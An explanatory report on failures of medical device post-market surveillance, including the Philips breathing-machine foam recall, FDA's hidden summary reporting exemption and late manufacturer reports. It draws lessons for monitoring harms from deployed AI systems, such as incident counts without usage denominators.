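# Lessons from failed medical device surveillance for monitoring deployed AI systems

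## What is post-market surveillance, and what would it mean for AI?

Post-market surveillance means collecting evidence about a product's safety after it goes on sale, and acting on that evidence. The practice is most developed for medicines and medical devices. Devices include surgical masks, artificial hips, pacemakers and diagnostic software. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees more than 190,000 distinct devices, according to *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress.

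Device surveillance has a mixed record. In several scandals, injuries built up for years while the manufacturer, a certifier or a regulator already had evidence of them. These failures are now relevant to AI because companies release AI systems to enormous numbers of people after limited testing, and someone has to find out whether those systems cause harm. Medical device rules cover AI sold for a medical purpose, such as reading scans, but mostly don't cover general-purpose AI (models usable for many tasks, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents).

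### Why tests before sale miss harm

Device trials are small. Rising and Moscovitch (2015), in *Characteristics of Pivotal Trials and FDA Review of Innovative Devices*, looked at 27 innovative high-risk devices that the FDA approved between 2006 and 2013. The median trial enrolled 297 patients, and the smallest, for a graft used to repair the aorta, enrolled 42. More recent trials look no bigger. Mooghali, Dhruva and colleagues (2025), in *Nonconcurrent Control Use in FDA Approval of High-Risk Medical Devices*, found a median of 191 patients on the device across 52 approvals from 2019 to 2023, though they included only devices that manufacturers had tested at least partly against old data or a fixed target.

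Suppose a trial of 300 patients records no case of some serious injury. If the true risk is *p*, the chance that all 300 patients escape it is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. At 95% confidence, the largest risk compatible with that result is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or just under 1%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the exact formula. Most people use the shortcut in *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, the "rule of three", which sets the upper limit at 3/*n* after no events in *n* patients.

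A trial of 300 patients with no injuries rules out only injury rates above about 1%. If the manufacturer sells the device to 100,000 people, the trial result is compatible with up to 1,000 injuries. A trial of this size would miss a risk of 1 in 1,000 about three times in four, and that risk would still injure around 100 of the 100,000 users. Ruling it out would take about 3,000 patients with no injuries.

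Even this rule overstates what a trial can detect, because it assumes that the investigators were looking for the injury and that it had time to happen. In Rising and Moscovitch's sample, the median follow-up for the main outcome was one year. Two of the devices were metal-on-metal hip resurfacing systems whose main outcome was measured at about two years, but patients hope to keep an artificial hip for much longer. Enrolling more patients in a two-year trial would not reveal that a part wears out in year six.

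Harms that are common anyway are hard to detect for a different reason. Some heart patients will have heart attacks with or without a new implant, so a trial can detect extra heart attacks only by comparing patients who got the implant with similar patients who did not. Of the 52 approvals that Mooghali and colleagues studied, 42 were based on studies with a single group of patients. Trials may also measure stand-ins for the outcomes patients care about. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* summarises work by Dhruva, Bero and Redberg, who found that 88% of the main outcomes in trials of high-risk heart devices were stand-ins, such as whether a doctor had succeeded in placing a wire.

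Many devices reach the US market without a clinical trial. The usual route for low- and medium-risk products that need FDA review is the 510(k), named after a section of the law, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Rising and Moscovitch note that such products only occasionally need clinical trial data, and that FDA aims to finish its review within 90 days. This reasoning is sensible for a slightly altered thermometer but less so for a new implant, because a small change in shape or material may alter how the implant behaves after five years in a body.

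Requiring bigger and longer trials would make patients wait longer for new devices. For the devices in Rising and Moscovitch's sample, the median time from the start of the main trial to approval was already four years and eight months, and these were products for people with few other options. At the time, FDA was proposing to accept less evidence before sale for such devices, on condition that manufacturers gathered the rest afterwards. That can benefit patients, but only if somebody gathers the remaining evidence and acts on it.

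### From an injury to a recall

Surveillance protects people only if four steps happen in order, each depending on the one before. First, someone notices a harm. Second, someone reports it to a body that can see more than one case. Third, someone compares the number of cases with the number expected. Fourth, someone warns users, changes the product or takes it off the market.

Patients and clinicians everywhere are the ones who have to notice problems with a device, which is difficult. Pain after a hip operation might come from the implant, the surgery or the patient's other illnesses. The patient has no way to know whether others with the same implant feel it too.

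FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)* sets out who must report device problems under US law. A manufacturer must report when it learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report malfunctions that would be likely to do so if they happened again. Hospitals must report suspected deaths to both FDA and the manufacturer, but serious injuries only to the manufacturer, unless they do not know who made the device. The required route from hospital to regulator for a serious injury therefore usually runs through the company that made the product. FDA encourages doctors and patients to report, but they have no duty to. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE, which FDA planned to fold into a single system for all its products by the end of May 2026.

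European and British law also puts the main reporting duty on the manufacturer. Manufacturers report to national authorities in the EU and to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) in the UK, using an online portal described in MHRA's *Medical devices*. UK patients and clinicians report separately through Yellow Card. Britain recently rewrote its rules, but according to MHRA's *Introduction and scope*, the new duties apply only to individual devices that reach the market after 16 June 2025. Older devices stay under the old rules, so two patients may have the same model of implant but be covered by different rules.

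Responsibility for the comparing step is more divided. FDA officials told GAO that they receive and review between 2 and 4 million reports a year of adverse events, which are deaths, injuries or malfunctions that may be connected with a device. In the EU, the manufacturer does much of this work. IPN's *MDCG 2025-10*, a summary of EU guidance from December 2025, lists the core steps as sources, collection, analysis, and conclusions or actions. These are close to the four-step chain, except that one company carries out most of them.

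In the EU, national authorities share the oversight of medical device manufacturers with private organisations called notified bodies. A notified body, paid by the manufacturer, certifies all but the lowest-risk devices before sale. After sale, manufacturers of riskier devices write periodic safety reports. According to EU guidance (MDCG, 2022), these reports should give the notified body and the national authorities access to all the surveillance data. The notified body can suspend or withdraw its certificate, and the authorities can restrict a device or order it off the market.

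Acting usually means a recall, which can involve either correcting a device or removing it from use. GAO counted 3,934 US device recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. The manufacturer had found the problem itself in 3,788 of them, or 96%. FDA found the problem in 145 cases and formally requested one further recall, but it ordered none. Congress gave FDA the power to order device recalls in 1990, and the agency has used it four times, most recently in 1992.

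The 96% could mean that manufacturers are good at finding faults, or that few faults come to light unless a manufacturer looks for them and discloses them. The recall data cannot show which, because they omit recalls that should have happened but didn't. FDA reviews a company's plan for a voluntary recall and can recommend changes, but officials told GAO that they have no legal power to make the company adopt them.

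### Counting cases and counting users

There are two broad ways to learn about harm after a product is sold. Passive surveillance relies on people noticing a harm and reporting it, as MAUDE and Yellow Card do. Active surveillance means regularly analysing the records of all users, harmed or not, to check for more harm than expected. The records may come from hospitals, insurers or a registry, which is a database that records every patient given a type of device and what happens to them afterwards.

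A serious weakness of passive reports, even when every report is accurate, is that they don't show how many people or uses were exposed to the product. Without that number, the denominator, a regulator can't calculate a rate of harm. Suppose a regulator has received 100 reports of injury from a device. If 1,000 people use it, 1 in 10 has been harmed, and the regulator should probably act that day. If 100,000 people use it, the figure is 1 in 1,000, which might be ordinary for that kind of surgery. Comparing counts alone can also lead the regulator to suspect the wrong product. A device with 500 reports among 100,000 users has five times as many reports as one with 100 among 1,000 users, but its reported rate is a twentieth as high.

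Sales figures only partly solve this problem, because nobody knows what share of injuries people report. If only 1 injury in 10 leads to a report, then 100 reports among 100,000 users represent 1,000 injured people, which is the 1% that the 300-patient trial could not rule out. Reporting habits also differ between companies. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, found that a couple of products accounted for most of the reports in their sample, and pointed out that those products' makers might simply be more diligent about reporting. FDA warns on its device reporting page that the reports alone cannot show how often an event happens or what caused it. According to GAO's *Medical Devices* (2024), FDA considers passive reporting inadequate without other methods.

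Active surveillance starts with a known number of people using a product and tracks how many are harmed. Say a registry follows 2,000 people with one model of artificial hip, and 240 of them need a repeat operation within five years. If the rate for other hips is 4%, only 80 would be expected. That gap is a signal, meaning a pattern in the data that suggests a product is causing more harm than expected. A surgeon who had implanted 20 of these hips would have seen two or three failures instead of one, and could easily have blamed bad luck. GAO reports that Kaiser Permanente, an American health provider, has used registries and patient records to identify devices with higher-than-expected rates of revision (a repeat operation to repair or replace an implant).

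A signal still needs investigation, because the patients who got one model of hip implant may have been younger or heavier than the rest. The records must also identify the device, and American records often don't. In 2012 Congress told FDA to build an active surveillance system for devices. By July 2024 the agency was planning to start with two devices, and its officials named missing device identifiers and uncertain funding as the main obstacles.

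### The same questions for AI

AI has almost the same small-trial problem. Suppose a developer, the company that builds and releases a model, runs 30,000 test conversations and sees no dangerous answer. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be 1 in 10,000. A service that handles 100 million conversations a day could then give 10,000 dangerous answers daily. The real position is worse, because the rule assumes that the tests are a fair sample of later use, and prompts a developer writes before release are not. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) argue more generally in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that risk depends on how people and institutions use a system, and that connecting a model to other tools can extend its abilities in ways nobody predicted.

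What would someone need to know about a released model? Stein and colleagues sort the information into three kinds, held in different places.

| Kind of information | Examples | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model is integrated | Number of users, volume of requests, use by industry or region | The model host, whose servers run the model |
| How people use it | Purpose of requests, tools the application can reach, chat logs | The application developer, whose product people see |
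| What incidents follow | Reports of harm, blocked misuse, surveys of people affected | No single holder; often clearer to outside observers |

An incident, the AI counterpart of an adverse event, is a harm or near-harm that may be connected with an AI system. The first row of the table supplies much of the denominator for an incident rate, and the third supplies the cases. The second row gives the circumstances, without which it is hard to tell whether the model contributed much to the harm.

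Sometimes one company holds most of this knowledge. OpenAI, for example, develops the models behind ChatGPT, hosts them and runs the application. In other cases the knowledge is divided. Stein and colleagues give the example of Mistral, a French developer whose model Microsoft hosted and offered to other firms to build on. In such a case the host processes the usage data, but its customers expect it to respect their privacy, and the developer may see little of the data. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the host may be a private person with a home computer, and then nobody can count the users.

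Little of this information reaches the public. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) uses the same three categories and finds that disclosure is limited overall, although some developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, publish broad usage statistics. Reporting to the best-known public incident databases is voluntary. But Stein and colleagues warn that a legal duty to report detected misuse would give companies a reason to detect less of it.

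AI incident databases therefore have roughly the same limitation as MAUDE, because they record cases without a denominator. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Chen, Chhun and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the databases cannot measure risk without knowing how widely people use the systems and what share of incidents they report. The paper makes an exception for self-driving cars, where mandatory reporting makes it possible to calculate incidents per distance travelled. But cars are unusually easy to monitor, because the operator knows how far each one has driven and a crash is hard to overlook. When someone follows bad medical advice from a chatbot at home and gets worse, the patient may never connect this to the advice, and the developer may never hear of it.

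## What happens when the manufacturer decides which harms to report?

Manufacturers file more than 95% of the reports in MAUDE (Schneider, 2025, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*), so what FDA knows about a device depends heavily on which complaints its manufacturer passes on. Philips Respironics received complaints about contaminated breathing machines for 11 years before it recalled the machines, and it withheld most of those complaints from FDA.

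### The foam in the breathing machines

Philips Respironics made ventilators and CPAP machines. A CPAP machine treats sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, by blowing air through a mask to keep the throat open. The machines' noise kept people awake. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, and the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* used company records, FDA files and more than 200 interviews to reconstruct what happened next. Soon after Philips took over Respironics, the company began packing the machines with polyester-based polyurethane foam, common in sofas and mattresses, to muffle the sound. Published studies showed that this foam breaks apart in heat and moisture, and Philips's main competitor chose a different one.

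In June 2010 Philips found foam particles inside a machine a customer had returned. It did not tell FDA about that report for roughly a decade. Other customers complained of black particles, dirt or a sticky substance. By the end of 2014 the company had more than 500 such reports, and by 2015 at least 25 complaints pointed to crumbling foam as the cause.

In 2015, another Philips subsidiary received complaints about degrading foam in ventilators in Japan. Philips repaired those machines but kept using the foam everywhere else. Field reports and complaints led to tests of the foam in 2016, according to FDA inspection findings described in RAPS's *FDA inspection turns up more problems for Philips Respironics*. In April 2018, an engineer wrote to the foam supplier that material was shedding into the air path of a ventilator, and called this "a potential safety concern". Philips then replaced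 the foam in some ventilators without alerting FDA or the public, but left most machines as they were. It did not open a formal investigation until 2019.

The FDA inspector found that executive-level managers at Philips had known about possible foam degradation since at least 31 January 2020. That spring, as COVID-19 spread, the company increased production of a ventilator that contained the same foam. Late that year, about a dozen company officials began two health hazard evaluations, and both rated the risk "unacceptable". In late April 2021, Philips alerted the FDA and mentioned possible risks on a call with investors. It did not notify the people using the machines until mid-June, when it announced a recall that eventually covered around 15 million devices.

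ProPublica counted more than 3,700 complaints that Philips had withheld from FDA over the 11 years. Philips handed them over only after the recall, having held more than 2,500 of them for over two years. Healio (2024) reports that FDA received 30 reports related to the recalled devices between 2011 and April 2021, none of which mentioned an injury or death. A separate ProPublica article says Philips sent hundreds of complaints in that decade, perhaps because it counted a wider range of problems. By either count, FDA saw only a small share of the complaints during that decade.

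### Philips's account, and what the foam did to people

Philips disputes much of this story. In a public question-and-answer document, Philips (2023) says it became aware of the issue and its potential significance in early 2021, and then acted. It told ProPublica that it had received a limited number of foam complaints, and that staff had evaluated them case by case and decided at the time that they did not need reporting. Philips said it filed them later "out of an abundance of caution". FDA told the reporters that Philips should have submitted numerous complaints that it had kept to itself.

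The engineer's 2018 email and the inspector's finding about executives make it hard to accept that nobody at Philips saw a safety problem before early 2021. But "potential significance" is a loose phrase. Someone could know that the foam crumbled without knowing whether it made people ill, and Philips now says that it mostly doesn't.

After the recall, Philips commissioned tests of the foam in the DreamStation, its best-known CPAP machine, and in similar models. The company says the chemicals the foam gives off fall within safety thresholds and are unlikely to cause "appreciable harm". However, the foam tested positive for genotoxicity, the ability to make cells mutate, which can lead to cancer. Philips says an outside assessment still found harm unlikely. Three experts who reviewed four of the tests for ProPublica rejected that conclusion. FDA also "maintains" its recommendations about the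 foam's potential health risks, according to the title of its statement *CDRH Provides Update on Philips June 2021 Recall* (Shuren, 2023).

Philips has also pointed to studies from France and Canada that found no higher cancer risk among users of its CPAP machines. These studies are probably the most useful evidence on cancer because they covered users in general, not only people who had complained. But the Canadian researchers did not know how regularly patients used their machines, and the French researchers said more time and a larger sample could give firmer results. A study of cancer also can't rule out the coughing and irritation that many users described.

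The number of death reports is weak evidence of how many deaths the machines caused. Between April 2021 and September 2023, FDA received more than 116,000 reports about them, 561 of which involved deaths, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Philips told the outlet that it had found no conclusive evidence linking the devices to those deaths. It is right that a report is not evidence that the device caused the outcome. Under the test in FDA's *Problems Reported with Recalled Philips Ventilators, BiPAP Machines, and CPAP Machines* (2024), a harm is reportable if the device "may have caused or contributed to" it, a deliberately low bar.

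Suppose 5 million people used the machines and 1% of them died each year for unrelated reasons. About 125,000 users would have died during those two and a half years even if the foam was harmless. The 561 reports of deaths could therefore all be coincidences, or they could be a small fraction of the deaths the foam caused. Reports rose from 30 in a decade to 116,000 in under three years mostly because people had heard about the recall and Philips had started filing.

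I would not say, then, that withholding the complaints killed a known number of people.

Nobody has established that figure. But users and their doctors lost about ten years in which someone outside the company could have studied the foam and they could have chosen another machine.

### The court order and the position in late 2026

In April 2024 a federal court entered a consent decree, a settlement enforceable as a court order, that barred Philips Respironics from making most sleep and respiratory devices at three Pennsylvania sites until it took specific safety measures (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Court Enjoins Philips Respironics*). The decree also covers Roy Jakobs, chief executive of the Dutch parent company (FDA, *Federal Court Enters Consent Decree Against Philips Respironics*). The company promised to hire an independent safety monitor and undergo regular inspections, ProPublica reports.

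Philips agreed in 2023 to pay at least $479 million to reimburse customers and others for the cost of the machines. In 2024 it agreed to pay $1.1 billion to settle the US personal injury claims, without admitting fault. Because of the settlement, no court has decided in those cases whether the foam made anyone ill.

Reuters' *Philips wins Dutch court battle with shareholders over recall* (2026) reports that in October 2026 an Amsterdam court refused shareholders' request for an inquiry into whether Philips executives had responded too late and misled investors. The court found no indication that Philips had known about the problems long before it gave a warning, and no reason to think that executives should have stepped in earlier at Respironics. This is hard to reconcile with the FDA inspector's findings, though the shareholders' case concerned the parent company and the inspector was examining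 the subsidiary. Perhaps the complaints never reached Philips executives, in which case the company's internal surveillance had also failed.

French prosecutors are still investigating possible aggravated fraud and failure to report safety risks. In the United States, Philips announced on 3 November 2026 that it had reached an agreement in principle with the Justice Department to settle criminal and civil investigations. An AFP report, Lecourrier.vn's *Philips annonce un accord "de principe" concernant le rappel d'appareils de sommeil* (2026), shows that Philips has set the money aside but not yet paid it. The company expects to pay in the first quarter of 2027, once the two sides finalise the documents. Darroch (2026), in *Philips settles sleep apnoea case with US regulators for €288m*, incorrectly describes the money as already paid.

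### How a complaint stops at the company

Suppose a customer tells a manufacturer about black dust in a breathing mask. An employee logs the complaint, and someone then has to judge whether it meets the "may have contributed" test or describes a reportable malfunction. If so, the company has 30 days to tell FDA, or five working days when the danger is urgent. Otherwise, the complaint stays in the company's files, and FDA is unlikely to learn of it unless the customer also reports it or an inspector opens the file.

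FDA can review and dismiss a harmless complaint that a manufacturer's staff report, but if they fail to report a serious one, nobody outside the company can correct the mistake. An AI developer is in much the same position as the manufacturer when a user complains that a chatbot gave dangerous advice, because the developer often holds the records and is the first to judge whether the complaint describes an incident.

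Most complaints are vague, so it is easy to conclude that the machine isn't to blame. Black dust could be foam from the machine or dirt from the bedroom. Judging each complaint separately makes the problem worse. If a reviewer thinks there is only a 1% chance that the machine is to blame for any one report of dust, closing that report seems reasonable. But if a company has 500 such reports, as Philips did by the end of 2014, and the chances are independent, the probability that the machine is to blame at least once is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. The chances aren't independent, since one innocent explanation might cover many of the complaints. But someone has to look at all 500 together to find out, and case-by-case review doesn't require that.

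Workload also gives manufacturers a reason to close complaints without investigating them. A proper investigation can mean getting the device back, taking it apart and questioning the user, whereas closing the complaint takes a few minutes. *The Impact of COVID-19 on Medical Device Reporting and Investigation* describes a backlog of devices that manufacturers had not investigated during the pandemic, and urges FDA to help them decide which to examine first.

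The manufacturer also has a financial incentive not to find a problem. Operating profits from Philips's ventilators, CPAP machines and related devices reached about $800 million in 2020, more than double the previous year's figure. When the company recalled the machines, its shares lost about two thirds of their value. A reviewer could sense that a foam problem would be unwelcome news without knowing either number. The result can be badly skewed even if nobody lies, because tired people with many vague complaints tend to choose the explanation that creates less trouble. Jakobs described the subsidiary's handling of complaints in similar terms: "They did some action and they closed it and carried on."

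That may be too generous to Philips. Former engineers and safety supervisors told ProPublica anonymously that top officials repeatedly dismissed the problem. But a regulator that worries only about dishonest companies will miss cases where everyone involved thought they were being reasonable.

Sometimes a company does not make the judgement at all. GAO describes a manufacturer of warming blankets for patients with hypothermia. Some of the blankets overheated and burned patients' skin. An FDA investigator inspected the site in 2023 and found that the manufacturer had not reported the burns to FDA and had no proper procedure for doing so. FDA sent a warning letter in March 2024, and the manufacturer began a recall that December.

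An inspection was valuable here because the public database cannot show what a company left out of it. The same limit applies to research on Essure, a contraceptive implant that reached patients in 2002. *Safety reporting of Essure medical device* (Zou, Davis and colleagues, 2023) analysed 4,994 MAUDE reports from ten months of 2018. Researchers can learn a lot about patients' symptoms from such reports, but not how many earlier complaints the manufacturer had judged unreportable.

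### How often manufacturers report late

*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2025) gives some idea of the scale. It compares the date each manufacturer said it had learned of an event with the date FDA received the report, for 4.4 million reports from 3,028 manufacturers between September 2019 and December 2022. The results below come from BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*.

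| When FDA received the report | Number of reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because dates were missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

In the study, manufacturers filed about 600,000 reports late, or 16% of those with valid dates. These included reports of 1,004 deaths and 198,051 injuries. Manufacturers were late more often with high-risk devices (22.4%) than with low-risk ones (6.9%). BMJ Group's headline figure of over 1.2 million late reports is higher because it also counts reports with unusable dates.

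Three companies accounted for 54.8% of the late reports: Becton Dickinson (25.2%), Medtronic (19.5%) and Dentsply (10.1%). Other manufacturers also file late. According to Medical Device Network, the average late rate per manufacturer is 23.4%. That is higher than the rate for all reports pooled, so companies that file few reports must tend to be late more often than those that file many.

Late reports also tended to arrive in batches. Schneider describes a glucose monitor that accounted for 7% of the study's late reports. Its manufacturer sent reports steadily and on time, then filed all the late ones in the month it issued a recall. Everhart said in AHCJ's *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025) that this pattern suggests companies may be holding back information, "maybe not in a nefarious way".

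A Becton Dickinson spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the company's late reports came from a review of 2 million service records, which followed an inspection in March 2020, and not from delayed customer complaints. This is a plausible defence against the charge of hiding complaints. But it also means that those records contained evidence of possible harm, some of it dating from 2018, that no one had treated as such.

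The study probably understates the problem. It relies on dates that manufacturers supplied, and it applies the 30-day limit to every report because MAUDE does not show which ones were due within five working days. Most importantly, it counts only reports that manufacturers eventually filed. Even the 3,700 complaints that Philips withheld would make up less than 1% of the late reports in the study.

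### Does only the manufacturer know enough to judge?

Manufacturers have a serious argument for continuing to decide which harms to report. They have the design documents, the test equipment, the returned devices and the complaints from other countries. An FDA reviewer can do very little with a report of "black particles in tube", while a manufacturer's engineer can open the machine and look at the foam. FDA already receives millions of reports a year, and sending it every vague complaint would make the important ones much harder to find.

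Manufacturers often judge adverse events without examining the device. According to *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device*, they had evaluated the device in only 37% of the 5.1 million adverse events reported from 2015 to 2019. They may be unable to examine it, for example because the patient has thrown it away or still has it implanted. But without that examination, a manufacturer's engineering knowledge gives it less of an advantage over an outsider.

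Philips had the expertise to identify the problem. Three years before the recall, its engineers had correctly worked out that the foam was disintegrating, but their knowledge didn't protect anyone because the company also controlled who else could have it. The legal test is whether the device *may* have contributed to harm, so a company can report that possibility within 30 days and continue investigating.

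There is a case for letting manufacturers investigate complaints, but not for making them the only people who see the ones they dismiss. Checking those dismissals need not take an enormous staff. If a company has wrongly closed 5% of its complaints, an inspector who reads 100 closed files at random has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). A sample that small could easily miss a rare fault, but it would expose a company that routinely closes complaints it should report. This works only if the inspector can recognise a bad decision and the company logged the complaints.

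Britain's new surveillance rules, in force since 16 June 2025, put more demands on manufacturers but leave them with the main duty to report. Karin Smyth, a health minister, told Parliament that the rules help both manufacturers and the regulator, MHRA, detect and monitor safety issues. Patients can also report problems directly to MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme, but the same answer, *Surgical Mesh Implants* (Smyth, 2025), shows the weakness of this route. In October 2024 MHRA surveyed patients who had had mesh implanted in rectopexy, an operation for bowel prolapse. A small majority said their symptoms had got worse afterwards, usually within a year, but relatively few respondents knew about Yellow Card.

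## Why did millions of injury reports fail to raise an alarm?

Philips kept its complaints from the FDA. The agency did receive thousands of reports a year about surgical staplers, but surgeons who searched the public database found almost nothing.

### What a MAUDE report contains

A MAUDE report is a form with fields for the device, its problem, the date and the type of reporter, plus a short account of the event. The reporter also classifies the event, usually as a death, injury or malfunction. *Device-related patient outcomes for coronary stents* defines these types. "Death" applies if the device may have caused or contributed to a death, or if nobody knows why the patient died. "Injury" covers life-threatening events that cause permanent damage or need treatment to prevent it. "Malfunction" means the device failed to perform to specification, whether or not anyone was hurt.

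Many reports contain little information. Zou and colleagues found that some Essure reports lacked the event date, the device problem or an account of the event. In counts that the FDA published for late April to late August 2026, the code for an adverse event with no identified device or use problem appears 72,988 times, and the code for insufficient information about the problem appears 17,981 times.

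Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must all file reports. US manufacturers usually have 30 days to do so, even for a death. *Global pharmacovigilance reporting* compares this with the EU, where the limit is two days for a serious public health threat, 10 for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health, and 15 for other serious incidents.

FDA officials say they review all 2 to 4 million reports a year, but they can't read most of them closely. Spending five minutes on each report would take about 100 full-time staff for 2 million reports and about 200 for 4 million. According to *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports* (2021), deaths are the only category in which FDA routinely reviews every report.

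### The summary reporting exemption

FDA struggled with the volume of reports long before it reached millions a year. In KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, former FDA official Larry Kessler recalls about 15 staff reviewing thousands of reports a month, many so alike that reading them one by one was "mind-numbing". Kessler proposed a solution to FDA's lawyers and to manufacturers, and the summary reporting exemption began in 2000. A manufacturer with an exemption could leave certain injuries and malfunctions, but not deaths, out of MAUDE and instead send them to FDA in a spreadsheet every quarter, half-year or year. Reviewers could then look for new problems or a jump in old ones.

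The exemption was a reasonable idea, because a reviewer learns very little from the ten-thousandth report of a familiar fault, and trends are easier to see in a spreadsheet than in individual forms. At first the exemption covered only a few devices, and FDA published the list.

The programme grew to cover about 100 devices, including mechanical ventilators and implantable defibrillators, and FDA stopped publishing the list. Manufacturers filed 431,000 of these reports in 2014 and 481,000 in 2017. KFF Health News, then called Kaiser Health News, exposed the programme in early 2019. By then, at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the hidden database since 2016. Robert Califf, who had led FDA until 2017, told the reporters he had never heard of it. Neither had the device experts at ECRI, a nonprofit that advises hospitals on device safety.

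A surgical stapler cuts tissue and seals it in one action. If it fails on a major blood vessel, the patient can bleed to death. Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon, saw one lock up during an appendix operation and searched MAUDE for similar cases. "There was nothing," Kwazneski said. But more than two thirds of the leading surgeons Kwazneski then surveyed had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

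In 2016, the public database, MAUDE, received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the hidden database received nearly 10,000 malfunction reports. A surgeon who checked MAUDE would have seen fewer than 1 in 100 of that year's reports.

The exemption also made it hard to compare brands. Medtronic, which owns the stapler maker Covidien, used it for stapler reports until July 2017, whereas Ethicon, the other major maker, said it did not. Christine Posin, a consultant to device companies, said sales representatives could print out only the public reports and use them to persuade a doctor to switch products. Trends in MAUDE became misleading too. Medtronic reported 1,000 injuries or malfunctions involving staples in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018, after the exemption ended. Much of the rise probably came from the change in where Medtronic filed, but someone reading only MAUDE might have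 thought the staples had become far more dangerous.

### Why FDA did not act on what it had

FDA had the spreadsheets, so secrecy doesn't fully explain the failure. An FDA official, S. Lori Brown, used them for a journal article in 2004. Brown counted more than 5,100 stapler reports in the programme's first 28 months, and called the 112 stapler deaths in the public data from 1994 to 2001 a "reason for concern". FDA began reviewing stapler safety 15 years after the article, soon after the KFF Health News story ran. If the reports had been public, surgeons and hospital buyers could have pressed for a review much earlier.

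FDA said the programme covered problems it already knew well and freed staff to work on new ones. In June 2019 the agency released the 5.7 million hidden records, which partly support this defence. KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database* counts 2.4 million reports about blood glucose meters, 2.1 million about dental implants and nearly half a million about breast implants. Together these make up almost nine tenths of the total. Common complaints about the meters were wrong messages on the display and loss of power, and a reviewer would probably gain little from reading 2.4 million such reports individually.

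Staplers accounted for just over 66,000 reports, or about 1%. But FDA should have called a danger "well known" only if it had understood and dealt with it, which it hadn't done for staplers. An FDA advisory panel recommended a higher risk class for them only in 2019, after the exposure. FDA later reclassified them, and in October 2021 it issued updated guidance and wrote to health care providers about using them safely.

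The released records also show that FDA enforced its own rules poorly. Of the 176 deaths they include, about two thirds were cardiac arrests in patients with certain heart valves, which the rules allowed, but the other 59 should not have been there. KFF Health News found that companies appeared to have revised only eight of the 59 in later filings. FDA replied that ineligible deaths made up 0.001% of all the reports. That is accurate, but since the rules allowed no other deaths, these were about the easiest errors a reviewer could look for.

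### Bulk filing after 2019

FDA had already revoked most of the exemptions in mid-2017. The replacement, introduced in 2018, is open to makers of more than 5,600 types of device, or 87% of all types, and they don't need to ask permission to use it. According to KFF Health News' *Device-Safety Experts To FDA*, the manufacturer files one detailed public report for each new kind of malfunction and can then send FDA later similar cases in a spreadsheet.

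This is better than the old system because it leaves a public trace. But one report can still cover many events, so anyone who only counts reports will undercount events. Separate exemptions, which FDA granted without public notice, have the same problem. One lets manufacturers combine injuries alleged in lawsuits into a single report. One such report on pelvic mesh, a fabric-like implant that holds up organs, came with a spreadsheet of 1,175 injured patients. Another exemption lets manufacturers summarise events they learn about from registries. By 2019, Edwards Lifesciences had used it to file summaries covering more than 1,800 deaths of patients with its Sapien 3 heart valve. Under the original programme, nearly all deaths were supposed to appear in MAUDE individually.

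Some reporting that was once hidden is now public. Dental implants were among the last devices to lose the old exemption, and companies filed 114,200 hidden reports about them in 2018. In FDA's counts for those four months of 2026, the most common problem was an implant failing to bond with bone, with 172,790 entries. But *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people* (Kenner, 2026) describes a new study that found FDA had let some companies send "incomplete, inaccurate, and delayed" information. The researchers estimated that at least 12,000 adverse events went uncounted as a result. That is under 1% of a year's reports, but it could matter a great deal if the missing reports concern only a few devices.

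An AI developer with hundreds of millions of users would also have a good argument for reporting incidents in bulk, since 10,000 separate forms about the same wrong answer would be redundant. The stapler case suggests that outsiders should be able to see which products have permission to report this way, how many incidents each summary covers and how badly people were hurt, and that someone at the regulator must be responsible for reading the summaries.

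### Missing, misfiled and duplicate reports

Even if manufacturers filed every report individually and on time, MAUDE would miss most harm, because clinicians and patients don't report most of it. *Evaluating the impact of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) on mortality* cites Craig and colleagues, who estimated that only about 0.5% of adverse device events in Australia reach the authorities. If that rate held elsewhere and injuries were reported independently of one another, a device that injured 100 people would have about a 60% chance of producing no reports (0.995¹⁰⁰).

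The 0.5% figure is unreliable for deaths, because people report them more readily. German authorities recorded 184 deaths associated with device incidents from 2005 to 2015, or about 17 a year. Dividing by 0.5% gives more than 3,000 a year, which the same paper says is probably too high. The true number could be almost anywhere between the two, a very wide range for a regulator deciding how serious the problem is.

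Under-reporting varies over time, as the surge in reports after the Philips recall showed. If it were constant, it would matter less, because a regulator could still detect a growing problem from a rise in one device's reports.

Reporters also misfile deaths. The 2021 study of death reports used software to search MAUDE from the end of 1991 to April 2020 for phrases such as "patient expired", and the researchers then read a sample by hand. The software found 290,141 reports that might describe a death. Reporters had filed 151,145 of them as deaths and the other 139,000 or so under different categories or none. Judging by the sample, about 31,552 of the reports not filed as deaths involved one. Reporters had therefore misfiled roughly 17% of all the deaths, and FDA does not routinely review every report outside the death category.

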